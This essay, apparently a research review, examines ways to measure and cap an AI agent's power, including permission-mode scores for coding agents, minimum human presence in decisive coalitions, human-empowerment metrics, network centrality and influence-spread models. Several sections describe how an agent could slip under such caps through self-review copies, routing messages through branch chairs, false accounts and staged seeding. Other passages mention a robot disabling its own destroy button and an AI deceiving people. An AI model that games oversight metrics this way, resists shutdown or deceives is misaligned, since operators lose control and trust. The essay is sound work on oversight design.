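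When Codex asks the user for approval, its main AI agent, the assistant, can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. The assistant's score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. Full access makes only two more outcomes possible, so an operator who checked only what the system can do would hardly notice the change. But the assistant no longer needs the user for the 279 outcomes, and its score rises to 1.000.

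The name of a setting can also mislead. OpenCode has a planning mode and a building mode, but the assistant can bring about the same 537 outcomes on its own in both.

In Gemini CLI, adding an AI reviewer leaves the number of possible outcomes at 552, but each outcome requires almost one more participant on average. In Yolo mode, the assistant's score falls by about half, from 0.916 to 0.468. The assistant can then bring about only 11 outcomes alone, those that are complete before the review.

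Everyone's Principal Authority score falls when an outcome requires more partners, so a lower score doesn't always mean less control. In Gemini CLI's default mode, the user must confirm 473 outcomes with or without the AI reviewer, yet adding the reviewer lowers the user's score from 0.395 to 0.263. The scores also don't show who has a veto. In the association's payments example, the treasurer belongs to every minimal group and so has a veto, while the agent belongs to only one. Both score 1/2, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index puts the treasurer well above the agent.

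A more serious weakness is that the measure counts a reviewer in full, however carelessly it reviews. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people accept most of the permission requests they receive. An agent can't lower its score by making copies that work alongside it, but it could by having a copy review its work. For an outcome that it could previously bring about alone, its score would fall from 1 to 1/2 even if the copy approved everything. A reviewer can also have power of its own, as in Codex, where it can bring about 134 outcomes without the assistant.

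AuthorityLens could support a ceiling, because the operator can compute the scores before the agent starts and set a maximum for Principal Authority. The scores don't provide a budget that the agent uses up, since deleting one file leaves it just as able to delete the next. The operator would also need to limit the number of copies separately, because a thousand copies that each score 0.764 are no worse by this measure than one.

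The average is also too loose a limit, because it gives every outcome the same weight regardless of how harmful or likely it is. If the operator of the association's agent listed 100 outcomes and set a ceiling of 0.5, the agent could have sole control of the fifty most dangerous. It would be safer to set a limit for each serious outcome, for example that the agent must never be able to suspend a member by itself. An operator can check such a rule with the researchers' method of finding minimal groups, but the method can miss a group, in which case an outcome that seems to need two participants may need only one.

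### A minimum number of humans

A rule that an AI agent may not act alone still permits two AI agents to act together. When Codex asks the user for approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes need a human. When an AI reviewer replaces the user, none do, though Authority Separation is 1.467 in both cases.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its model tracks how decisive (winning) coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

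The last of these is important because size alone can be misleading. Suppose the association's board has five human members and decides by majority. Any three of them are decisive, so every decision has the support of at least three humans. Now the board gives two AI agents a seat each. The smallest decisive coalition grows from three members to four, but two humans and the two agents can now form a majority that the other three humans can't stop. Ten of the 35 possible coalitions of four contain only two humans.

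Moon and Boudreaux call this route to losing control "AI enfranchisement". The second is "human disenfranchisement", in which people stop taking part in the decision, as would happen if the board replaced three of its members with an automated process. The third is control of the agenda, which the AI can have without a vote.

For high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, they propose that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. Such a floor has much the same effect as a ceiling on the AI agents' joint power. The association's board could meet a floor of three humans by requiring four votes for every decision, at least three of them from people. The two agents could still vote, but their votes could no longer replace any of the three required human votes.

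A floor is easy to check from the rules, which makes it more practical than most of the measures so far. But it only covers who takes part, not what they contribute. Three board members who approve whatever the agents recommend would satisfy it. So would three who choose between two budgets drafted by an agent that left out a third they would have preferred.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux suggests further warning signs. An organisation could track how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. These measures are useful, but a low rate of overriding is ambiguous, because the treasurer would rarely overrule either an agent that controlled him or one that merely predicted what he wanted, like Dahl's chameleon in the Senate.

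Boudreaux worries most about the trend towards handing tasks to AI. Each decision to do so may be reasonable, but thousands of them can leave no human really deciding anything. He thinks this could be hard to reverse because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many processes would be expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also test whether they could still return to human decision-making. A minimum requirement for human decision-making that covers only high-stakes decisions would not prevent a gradual loss of control over the others.

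At the model's formal end point, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An observer can measure how far a system is from that point, but the point isn't specific to AI. A human chair who decided everything alone would also be a single minimal coalition, so the observer has to check who its members are. The researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. For now, their work provides a diagnosis and a kind of minimum standard, but no penalty for single actions.

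### The power that people keep

People can take part in every decision and still be unable to get much of what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures how many different goals a person could reach if they tried. The follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a revised version of the measure largely from axioms, one of which is that a goal nobody can reach shouldn't count.

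For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that they would reach it, reduced if it takes a long time. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what the AI and other people are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

A member who can be sure of getting whichever of four things they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, and delay doesn't matter, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the member has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The follow-up permits other exponents above 1 but argues that 2 is a natural choice.

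The AI doesn't need to know what anyone wants, because the sum covers all the goals they might have. This avoids the dispute about people's real interests that troubled Lukes. However, the AI needs a model of the world good enough to predict what people could achieve, and someone has to choose the list of goals.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a human from part of the grid, and only a robot could open it. The robot was rewarded during training for increasing the human's power but had no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move away, leaving the doorway clear for the human.

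That grid contained only one human. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their assistant could move boxes that block people's paths, and it was rewarded in training for increasing the user's empowerment, the kind of score that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested for agents. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

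The assistant harmed the bystander without aiming to, because its objective did not include the bystander's empowerment. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. A floor under the manager's power would not protect the team. Similarly, if the association's agent works for the board, the floor has to protect ordinary members as well.

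One might use a floor under everyone's combined power, but then it matters how the measure combines them. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores with the formula

Combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

The parameter ξ determines how strongly the measure protects the weakest. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, which is a choice between two sure options. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person's term alone becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and the combined power falls, however much power the other person gains.

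This protection weakens as the group grows. With three people who have one bit each, the sum starts at 1.5. An AI could take away one person's last choice and more than make up for it by giving the other two over two bits each. In the follow-up, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to others cannot offset this loss if at most 2^ξ − 1 people gain. To protect each of the association's 1,000 members against gains by the other 999, ξ would have to be about 10. With ξ = 1, the value they used in the grid, a small benefit to many members could outweigh one member's loss of all choice. An operator who wants to rule this out might do better to set a separate floor for each member.

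Heitzig and Potham propose the measure mainly for an AI to increase, and they admit that this could have several side effects. A robot that could disable its own pause and destroy buttons would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it gave people a great deal of power, it might disable the pause button too. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example if it did research and only it could understand some of the results. It might also deceive people about how others are likely to behave, if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less.

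Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since each would occur only when it increased people's combined power. That seems too generous to the measure. A robot that prevents people from destroying it has taken away a choice that matters more than most, and the formula doesn't reflect this because it counts all goals equally. They do call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and warn that an inaccurate model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking".

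To limit the damage from such errors, they would have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. It may be hard to get a language model to do this through instructions alone. Heitzig describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that is instructed to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximise it. The agent often tells people that it is trying to maximise their empowerment.

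The follow-up also mentions using the measure to constrain an AI that has some other goal. The AI would not be allowed to let people's long-term power decrease, or fall below its starting level. Such a floor would suit the association's agent better, since its job is to write letters and pay bills. But Heitzig and Potham warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If the association loses its meeting hall in a fire, the members' power falls whatever the agent does, and a strict floor would leave the agent with no permitted action. The operator could instead compare the members' power with what it would have been without the agent, but would have to estimate the latter.

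A minimum level of human power also doesn't limit the agent's power. If the agent's research gives members one more bit of power and gives the agent ten, the minimum is still met.

In principle, the measure could also support a budget that limits how many bits of power an agent's actions take from a person. Cutting a member's sure options from four to two would use one bit of the budget, as would cutting them from two to one. A single cut from four to one would use two bits, so splitting the action would not reduce the total. The budget would suit actions such as suspending a member or removing an item from the agenda.

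But such a budget wouldn't count most persuasion. A letter that convinces a member to support a higher fee leaves the member just as able to vote against it, and the measure ignores which result the member wants. The formula also averages over everything the other members might want, so convincing 500 of them wouldn't reduce anyone else's score. The agent could therefore win the vote on the fee by letter alone without using any of its budget.

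## Network centrality: scoring an agent by its position

How far the agent's letters reach depends partly on whom it is in contact with and whom those people know. Network researchers draw such contacts as links between nodes, which here are people and AI agents. A centrality score rates a node's position only by the pattern of links, not by the node's wealth, office or skill.

### Four scores for five people in a line

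In *Centrality in Social Networks*, Freeman (1978) reduced the measures then in use to three ideas: degree, closeness and betweenness. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich had proposed a fourth, eigenvector centrality, in 1972. Suppose five people stand in a line, C–B–A–B–C, and each talks only to the people next to them.

- *Degree* is the number of links a person has. A and both Bs have two, and each C has one.
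- *Closeness* is the number of other people divided by the sum of the distances to them, where distance means the number of links on the shortest route. A is one link from each B and two from each C, so A's closeness is 4/6.
- *Betweenness* is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest route runs through the person. If a pair has several equally short routes, the person gets credit for the fraction they are on.
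- *Eigenvector centrality* makes each person's score proportional to the sum of their neighbours' scores, so a link to a well-connected person is worth more. The scores solve λeᵢ = Σ Rᵢⱼeⱼ, where Rᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table R. In this line, λ is √3.

| | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector, with A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
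| A | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.87 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

### What each score assumes about how things travel

Borgatti argued in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that each centrality measure makes a hidden assumption about what flows through the network. He classified flows by the routes they can take and by how they spread. A package is in one place at a time, gossip is copied from one person to the next, and a broadcast goes to all of a person's contacts at once.

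Degree covers only what passes directly from one neighbor to another. Closeness fits something that arrives by the shortest route, either because the sender knows that route or because it spreads along every route and only the first arrival matters. Betweenness fits a package that always takes the shortest route. Eigenvector centrality fits an opinion that people keep passing to all their contacts, including the person they got it from.

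When members repeat to each other what the agent wrote, the process is more like gossip than package delivery. According to the blog Connectedness (2005), Borgatti's table of measures had no established measure for gossip. Newman pointed out in *A measure of betweenness centrality* that in most networks information doesn't travel only by the shortest routes.

The assumption can change the score a lot. Suppose a member in the north can reach a member in the south through the agent, or by a slightly longer route through two other members. Betweenness gives the agent full credit for this pair because the shortest route runs through it. Flow betweenness measures how much could pass between the two if they used every route. If each link carries one message at a time, two messages can travel at once and the agent carries one of them, so it gets half the credit. In Newman's version, the message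 moves to a random contact at each step until it arrives. It arrives through the agent three-fifths of the time.

If the agent held the message back, the northern member could still send it by the other route. The full credit therefore overstates the agent's control, unless the members don't know about that route.

### Well-connected neighbours can help or compete

Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, replaced the single eigenvector score with a family of scores:

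c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

Here R is the table of links, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Each neighbour adds a fixed amount α to a person's score, plus β times the neighbour's own score. α only sets the scale, while β determines how much the neighbours' own connections matter and whether they raise or lower the person's score. If β is zero, the score is proportional to degree.

With α = 1, the five people in the line score as follows.

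| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With β at 0.5, each B adds 1 + 0.5 × 14 = 8 to A's score, and A comes first. With the same links but β at −0.5, each B adds 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and A ties for last.

A positive β suits a communication network, because contacts who hear more have more to pass on. Bonacich shows that β can then represent the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With α = 1, the score is the expected number of messages that a person sets off, directly or indirectly. A negative β suits bargaining, because a seller does better when the buyers have fewer other sellers to choose from.

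The score counts messages, not the people they reach, which limits its use as a unit that an operator could deduct from a budget. A's 16 messages can reach only four others, because the formula lets a message go back the way it came. The score is also very sensitive to β, the probability of passing a message on. Increasing β from 0.5 to 0.55 raises A's score from 16 to about 45, and above about 0.58 the expected number of messages is infinite.

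Even the ranking can depend on β. In one of Bonacich's examples, a boss has one subordinate, who has two subordinates of their own. With α = 1, the boss scores 1 + 2β and the subordinate scores 2, so the boss ranks higher only if orders get passed down more than half the time. The sociologist Michael Taylor had dismissed an earlier score of this kind because it would probably give the head of the secretarial pool more status than the organisation's president. Bonacich replied that this happens only if the researcher counts subordinates and ignores the subordinates' own standing.

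### The bargaining experiments

In 1983, Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi published evidence that central people need not be powerful. Bonacich designed his family of scores partly to explain their results. The main links in their five-person network formed the same line, C–B–A–B–C. In each round, two people with a main link could divide 24 points if they agreed on the split. Other links were worth only 8 points. Each person could make at most one deal per round.

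Closeness and betweenness both rank A first, but the Bs gained the most. Of the 24 points in each deal, the Bs averaged 13.97 when dealing with A, leaving A about 10, and 15.43 when dealing with a C, leaving the C about 8.6.

The reason is that with five people and one deal each, somebody is always left without a deal. If A deals with one B, the C next to that B is left out, and if both Bs deal with their Cs, A is left out. Whenever the group makes two 24-point deals, both Bs are in them, so A and the Cs have to offer a B good terms.

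A negative β reproduces this order. At −0.4, with α = 1, B scores about 1.5, A about 0.8 and C about 0.4.

Cook and colleagues also ran computer simulations of this network and of networks with 7, 10 and 13 positions. In all four, the people in B's position got more than half the points from both kinds of partner, with averages between 15.21 and 20.00.

In the seven-person network, A is connected to three Bs, and each B is connected to its own C. The formula wrongly scores A highest whatever β is. To correct this, Bonacich let the Cs add to the Bs' scores but not the reverse. He admits this change was ad hoc, and it gives the right answer only when β is about −0.4 or lower. The experiments are therefore good evidence that centrality and power can differ, but weaker evidence that this formula can predict power in an untested network. The evidence is also limited because only the five-person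 results come from real people.

In other experiments, researchers restricted who could communicate with whom, and the person in the most central position typically became the leader, the opposite of what Cook and colleagues found. The results seem to differ because of what the links carry. Someone who passes information to one contact can still pass it to another, whereas in the bargaining game a deal with one partner ruled out a deal with the next.

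Roy and Bonacich studied American railroads that shared directors in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The most central railroads in the whole network weren't particularly important, because power lay in separate communities of interest and these railroads were on the edge of all of them.

The association's agent could be in both situations at once. It passes on news, so well-connected contacts extend its reach. It might also negotiate with three conference venues, where it does better if the venues have no other customers. An operator would need a different β for each activity, and the pattern of links doesn't show which one applies.

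### An assistant that talks to everyone

If the agent writes to all 1,000 members and no two members are in contact with each other, the network is a star with the agent at the centre. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* repeats Freeman's observation that degree, closeness and betweenness all reach their maximum at the centre of a star, and adds that this property could serve as the definition of a proper centrality measure. The agent has 1,000 links and a closeness of 1, and it lies on the only route between each of the 499,500 pairs of members. Its eigenvector score is about 32 times a member's.

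The agent has the same centrality scores whether it only sends receipts for the annual subscription or spends the year campaigning for a higher fee. A consultant who speaks only to the treasurer has a degree of 1 but may decide every contract the association signs.

Weighting each link by the number of messages it carries would make twelve monthly receipts count for more than one letter that changes a vote. It would be better to weight each link by how much its letters change what the member does, but that is Dahl's measure, and an operator who already had it for every letter could add up the values without drawing a network.

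Bonacich acknowledges that his score leaves out contacts outside the network, the quality of the information people provide, the value of what they trade, and differences in their rights and duties. He warns that it can be very misleading unless the members are equal in these respects. An AI agent that can hold a thousand conversations at once and consult records of them all is not equal to a member who makes one phone call at a time.

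### Position and control

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares methods by how well they identify who ultimately controls a decision and who acts as an intermediary. (It uses "influence" for a capacity to affect others' decisions, which counts as power here.) It finds that degree, eigenvector centrality and closeness describe how visible or well connected someone is but reveal little about control, and that betweenness and its variants are better at finding intermediaries.

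Much of their evidence comes from company ownership, where control depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose a shareholder owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of another. A measure that multiplies shares along the chain gives the shareholder 36% of the second company. But if a majority of votes decides everything, the shareholder fully controls both companies.

Flow measures can also overcount. When companies own shares in each other, some of these measures count the same control again each time it goes round the loop of ownership, much as A's messages in the line are counted again when they come back.

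Abeltino and colleagues describe hybrid measures that combine flow with pivotal votes, including the Network Power Index. Like the Shapley–Shubik index, it puts each company's shareholders in a random order and finds the pivotal one. It treats that shareholder as controlling the company, follows the control through the rest of the network, and averages the results over many orders. In the example, the 60% owner is always pivotal, so the index is much closer to the truth than 36%, though it gives less weight to longer chains.

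A measure of this kind could show whether the agent controls a meeting indirectly, for example by holding most of the proxies in a branch that votes as a bloc. It would not apply to the letters, because they carry no votes.

### Scores that other people change

If the operator charged the agent for its centrality, most of the charges would come from the wrong events. The agent would not be charged for sending a letter to someone it already writes to, because the letter adds no link. But conversations the agent has no part in can change its score a great deal.

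Suppose the association has ten branches of 100 members, and each branch has a chair. The table shows the agent's scores in four situations. Degree is the share of members the agent writes to, and betweenness is the share of pairs of members whose shortest route runs through the agent.

| Who talks to whom | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to everyone, and members have no other contacts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
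| The agent writes to everyone, and members also talk within their branches | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The agent writes only to the chairs, who talk to their own branches | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The agent writes only to the chairs, who also talk to one another | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the chairs quarrel and stop speaking, the agent's betweenness goes from 0 to 0.90. The agent did nothing to cause this, but it has become more powerful because news now travels between branches only if the agent passes it on. A ceiling on how much power the agent holds should count this increase, but deducting it from the agent's budget would be unfair.

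The operator also has to know which links exist. It can compute degree from its own log of the agent's messages. For closeness and betweenness, it would need to know which members talk to each other, including by telephone and in person. Members may reasonably refuse to report this. If the operator doesn't know that the chairs talk to one another, it will compute a betweenness of 0.90 when the true figure is 0.

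The top and bottom rows show how an agent could get under a ceiling on centrality. By writing to ten chairs instead of a thousand members, it cuts its degree to a hundredth, halves its closeness and loses all its betweenness. If the chairs forward what it writes, every member still reads it. Centrality is often used to choose seeds like these chairs, the people to contact first so that a message spreads.

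Lizurej, Michalak and Dziembowski describe adversarial social network analysis, a field that studies how to rewire networks to evade such tools. Studies find that people can lower their centrality this way while largely keeping their ability to spread influence.

### False accounts

An agent can also change its scores by opening more accounts. Suppose it uses ten accounts, each writing to one branch, and members have no other contacts. Each account has a degree of 0.1, and an operator who knows that all ten belong to the same agent can add these scores to get their combined degree of 1.

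Adding the accounts' scores doesn't work for betweenness. A message from one branch to another passes through two of the accounts, so it is counted twice. Each account has a betweenness of 0.19 and the total is 1.9, but a single agent's betweenness can't exceed 1. If the accounts pass messages to each other where the operator can't see, the branches appear to have no contact. Each account then has a betweenness of 0.01, and the total is 0.10.

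Computer scientists call false accounts "sybils" and have studied them mainly in reputation systems, where the worry is that someone will use them to inflate a score. The best-known example of such a system is PageRank, the score behind Google's original search engine. It measures how often someone would land on a given page by following links at random and occasionally jumping to a random page. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by linking only to one partner page that links straight back, so a single false page is enough to inflate a score.

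According to Traupman's summary, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that any reputation score that stays the same when the nodes swap names is vulnerable in theory to false accounts. Degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality are all scores of this kind, because they depend only on the pattern of links. Someone could build a complete copy of the network out of false accounts, and the copy of the most central person would score exactly as high as the original.

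The solution is to treat some nodes differently from others. Hopcroft and Sheldon score a page by the chance that a reader following links at random reaches it before jumping elsewhere. A page can't change this score by altering its own links, and if the reader always starts from a fixed list of trusted pages, creating false pages doesn't help either. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that under one well-known scheme, no false account can score higher than its creator, but the accounts' combined score can still grow far out of proportion to the work behind it, which is a problem for anyone who sets limits account by account.

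False accounts can also lower an agent's score, which helps it stay under a ceiling. If the agent writes to 500 of the 1,000 members, its degree is 0.5. If it then registers 1,000 fake members and never writes to them, its degree falls to 0.25. As with the power indices, the result depends on who is on the list. Unlike a search engine, the association can check its membership roll and leave out any account that doesn't belong to a real person. It would still need a way to tell which outside accounts the agent runs.

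### A limit on contacts

Degree is the most practical of the four scores for setting a ceiling. It has a true zero, doubling the contacts doubles the score, and the operator can check the total before the agent writes to anyone new. A limit of 200 contacts would restrict how many members the agent can try to influence directly, though not whom those members talk to.

Betweenness suggests a different rule, that no two members should depend on the agent to reach each other. Without mapping everyone's friendships, the operator could publish a directory, or introduce the chairs to one another and give them a mailing list that the agent doesn't run. This would reduce the agent's power to delay or filter messages without restricting the agent itself.

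Neither rule limits what the agent does with the contacts it is allowed. An agent with 200 contacts has the same degree whether it sends them receipts or campaign messages.

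## Models of how influence spreads

An agent with a limit of 200 contacts can influence far more than 200 people, because its contacts may repeat what it tells them. If a model of how influence spreads could predict how many people each message would influence, the operator could count that number toward the agent's limit.

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies two of the most widely used models. In both, a person is active if they have adopted an idea or a product, and inactive otherwise. Some people, called seeds, are active from the start. Others become active as more of their contacts do, and in the basic versions nobody becomes inactive again.

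### Two models, step by step

In the *independent cascade* model, a person who becomes active gets a single chance to activate each contact who is still inactive. Each attempt succeeds with a probability assigned to the link between the two people, regardless of what has happened before. If it succeeds, the contact becomes active at the next step and gets a chance with each of their own inactive contacts. The process ends when a step activates nobody.

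In the *linear threshold* model, every link has a weight, and the weights on the links into one person add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and becomes active once the weights on the links from their active contacts add up to at least that threshold. Nothing else in the model is random. The random thresholds represent the researcher's uncertainty about how easily each person follows others.

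The cascade model suits news, because people need to hear it only once. The threshold model is better for something like a petition that members sign after enough of their colleagues have.

For a set of seeds A, Kempe and colleagues write σ(A) for the expected spread, which is the average number of people active at the end, including the seeds.

### What one more seed costs

Suppose members P and Q each talk to a third member, R, and nobody else is involved. In the cascade model, each passes a message to R with probability 0.5. If the agent seeds only P, the expected spread is 1 for P plus 0.5 for R, or 1.5. If it seeds Q as well, R misses the message only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.25. The expected spread is then 2 for P and Q plus 0.75 for R, or 2.75, so adding Q increases it by 1.25.

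In the threshold model, suppose P and Q each have a weight of 0.5 on R. P alone activates R if R's threshold is at most 0.5, which happens half the time, so P's expected spread is again 1.5. P and Q together have a weight of 1, which always reaches the threshold, so their spread is 3. Adding Q to P therefore increases the expected spread by 1.5.

Alternatively, R might act only when both P and Q urge R to. Seeding P then influences only P, and adding Q influences both Q and R.

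| How R decides | Charge for P | Charge for Q, after P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, probability 0.5 each | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Linear threshold, weight 0.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| R needs to hear from both | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The amount of influence counted against the agent's limit for writing to Q depends on which model is used. The cascade and threshold models give the same result for P, so an operator who had only seen the agent write to P could not tell which model is right.

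The charge for each letter also depends on the order in which the agent sends them. If it writes to Q first, the charges for P and Q are swapped. The total is the same in either order. As with Dahl's measure, one agent can't reduce its total charge by splitting its mailing if each charge takes account of the earlier letters. Two agents with separate budgets are a harder case. Under the cascade model, the one that writes second is charged less for the same letter, and the operator needs a rule for dividing their joint effect.

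In an earlier model by Richardson and Domingos, a person's chance of adopting is a weighted sum of the effects on them. Each seed therefore adds the same amount whoever the other seeds are, and order doesn't matter. This would be convenient for a budget, but it assumes that two letters never duplicate each other and never work only in combination.

The three rows also assume that a letter to P always makes P active. Kempe and colleagues extend their analysis to marketing that may fail to win over the first person. If a letter raises the chance that P adopts the idea by 0.06, and P then passes it to R half the time, the charge is 0.06 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.09. In this form, expected spread adds later effects, such as P's influence on R, to Dahl's measure.

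### Choosing the best seeds

Kempe and colleagues studied how to maximize influence, not how to limit it. Domingos and Richardson had asked how a company with data on a social network should choose a few customers to receive free samples and spread the product by word of mouth. The *influence maximization* problem is to find, for a given number k, the set of k seeds with the largest expected spread.

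There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten seeds from the association's 1,000 members, which is too many to try. Kempe and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in both models, so an efficient exact method would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient solution.

The greedy algorithm is a simple method that gets reasonably close to the largest possible expected spread. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who increases the expected spread the most. For ten seeds, it compares about 10,000 sets. Suppose three branch chairs pass on everything they hear. Chair X tells members 2, 3, 4 and 5, chair Y tells members 1, 2 and 3, and chair Z tells members 4, 5 and 6. With two seeds, the greedy algorithm picks X first, because X reaches five people, including X. Adding Y or Z then reaches only two more, for a total of seven. The best pair is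 Y and Z, who together reach eight.

The greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible spread, or about 63%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A new seed v adds at least as much to a set S as it does to any larger set T that contains S:

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

In the proof for the cascade model, the coins for all links are tossed before the cascade starts. Links that would succeed are "live", and a person ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to them from a seed. For any outcome of the tosses, a new seed adds only the people it can reach that no earlier seed can, and adding more earlier seeds never increases that number. Because this is true for every outcome, it is also true on average.

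With diminishing returns, each of the k choices closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible spread, so after k choices at most about 37% of the original gap is left.

The third row of the table breaks the rule, because Q adds one person when chosen alone but two when chosen after P. Kempe and colleagues show that when everyone has a fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute. Their own model avoids this problem by using random thresholds, which average over people who are easy and hard to persuade.

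They also compared the greedy algorithm with two methods based on centrality, one that chooses the people with the most links and one that chooses those closest to everyone else. On large collaboration networks, the greedy algorithm did significantly better than both. A likely reason is that central people often share contacts, so choosing a second one reaches few new people. This is further evidence that capping centrality would be a poor way to limit spread.

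### Counting seeds instead of people

The budget k limits the number of seeds, not how far their influence spreads. This suits a company that pays for each free sample and wants the most spread, but the agent's operator wants to limit spread. If the operator allowed the agent ten seeds a month, the agent could run the greedy algorithm and write to the ten members whose messages travel furthest.

The agent could also reach more people with the same ten letters by spacing them out. Suppose it writes to P and waits. A letter to Q then adds only Q if P has told R, and 1.5 people on average if P hasn't. If the agent can see whether P has told R, it can send its next letter to someone else when Q would add little. In simulations reported in *Balancing Speed and Coverage by Sequential Seeding in Complex Networks* (2016), choosing the same number of seeds in stages instead of all at once sometimes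 increased coverage by more than 50%, though the spread took longer.

In the same simulations, coverage depended only a little on the share of people seeded and how they were ranked. It depended much more on the probability of passing the message on and the shape of the network. An agent with a limit on how many people it can seed might therefore do best to write a message that members are more likely to repeat.

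Researchers disagree about how much an agent gains by choosing its seeds well. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) summarises a result by Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, who compare the best k seeds, chosen with full knowledge of the network, with k + x seeds chosen at random. In large enough networks, the random seeds spread the message further, as long as x grows with the network, however slowly.

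A few random seeds can spread influence almost as widely as carefully chosen ones. Suppose the live links join 40% of the members into one large cluster. Any seed inside the cluster reaches everyone in it, so a second seed there adds nothing. A single random seed has a 60% chance of missing the cluster, but the chance that every seed misses it falls to about 8% with five seeds and to less than 1% with ten.

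If the result applies to the association, hiding the members' friendships from the agent would do little to limit how far its message spreads, because the agent could compensate by sending a few more letters. But a cap on the number of seeds would work almost as well even if the agent chose them carefully, since the best seeds would spread the message only slightly further than the same number of random ones.

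But the result is an average over random networks and covers only messages that reach a sizeable share of the population. The choice of seeds seems to matter more when people need to hear from several contacts before they act. In simulations of this kind of spread, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) found that random seeds achieved about 50% of the best possible spread, while a greedy method based on the network's communities achieved about 80%.

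*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compared two ways of choosing seeds, the people from whom influence starts to spread. One was to choose them at random, and the other was to choose one person and some of that person's neighbours. In networks where people's contacts tend to know each other and a single contact rarely persuades anyone, random seeds did worse because they were too scattered to reinforce one another. In random networks, random seeds had a slight advantage.

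A member probably needs to hear about a new venue from only one contact to pass the news on, but may need to hear from several before opposing the board in public. If so, an operator who capped the agent at ten seeds would limit the spread of the news fairly predictably but would hardly limit the spread of opposition, because that would depend on which ten members the agent picked.

### Computing the spread

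A budget based on the number of people a message influences avoids these problems, but the operator has to compute the spread before the agent sends the message. No known method does this exactly and quickly for every network. If each of the 1,000 members has five contacts, there are 5,000 attempts at influence that could each succeed or fail, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes.

The operator can instead run the model many times and average the number of people who end up active. Kempe and colleagues note that, with enough runs, this estimate is very likely to be as close to the true value as the operator wants. In an association of 1,000 people, 10,000 runs give a standard error of at most five people. When the greedy algorithm uses such estimates, its guarantee falls only slightly below 63%.

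The simulation's accuracy depends on the probabilities in it, which are much harder to get. If everyone who hears a message passes it to an average of 0.8 new people, the expected spread from one seed in a very large network is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. If the true average is 0.9, the spread is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. A small error in estimating how often people repeat the agent's messages could therefore make the charge several times too low, and running more simulations wouldn't correct it.

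### Averages and rare cascades

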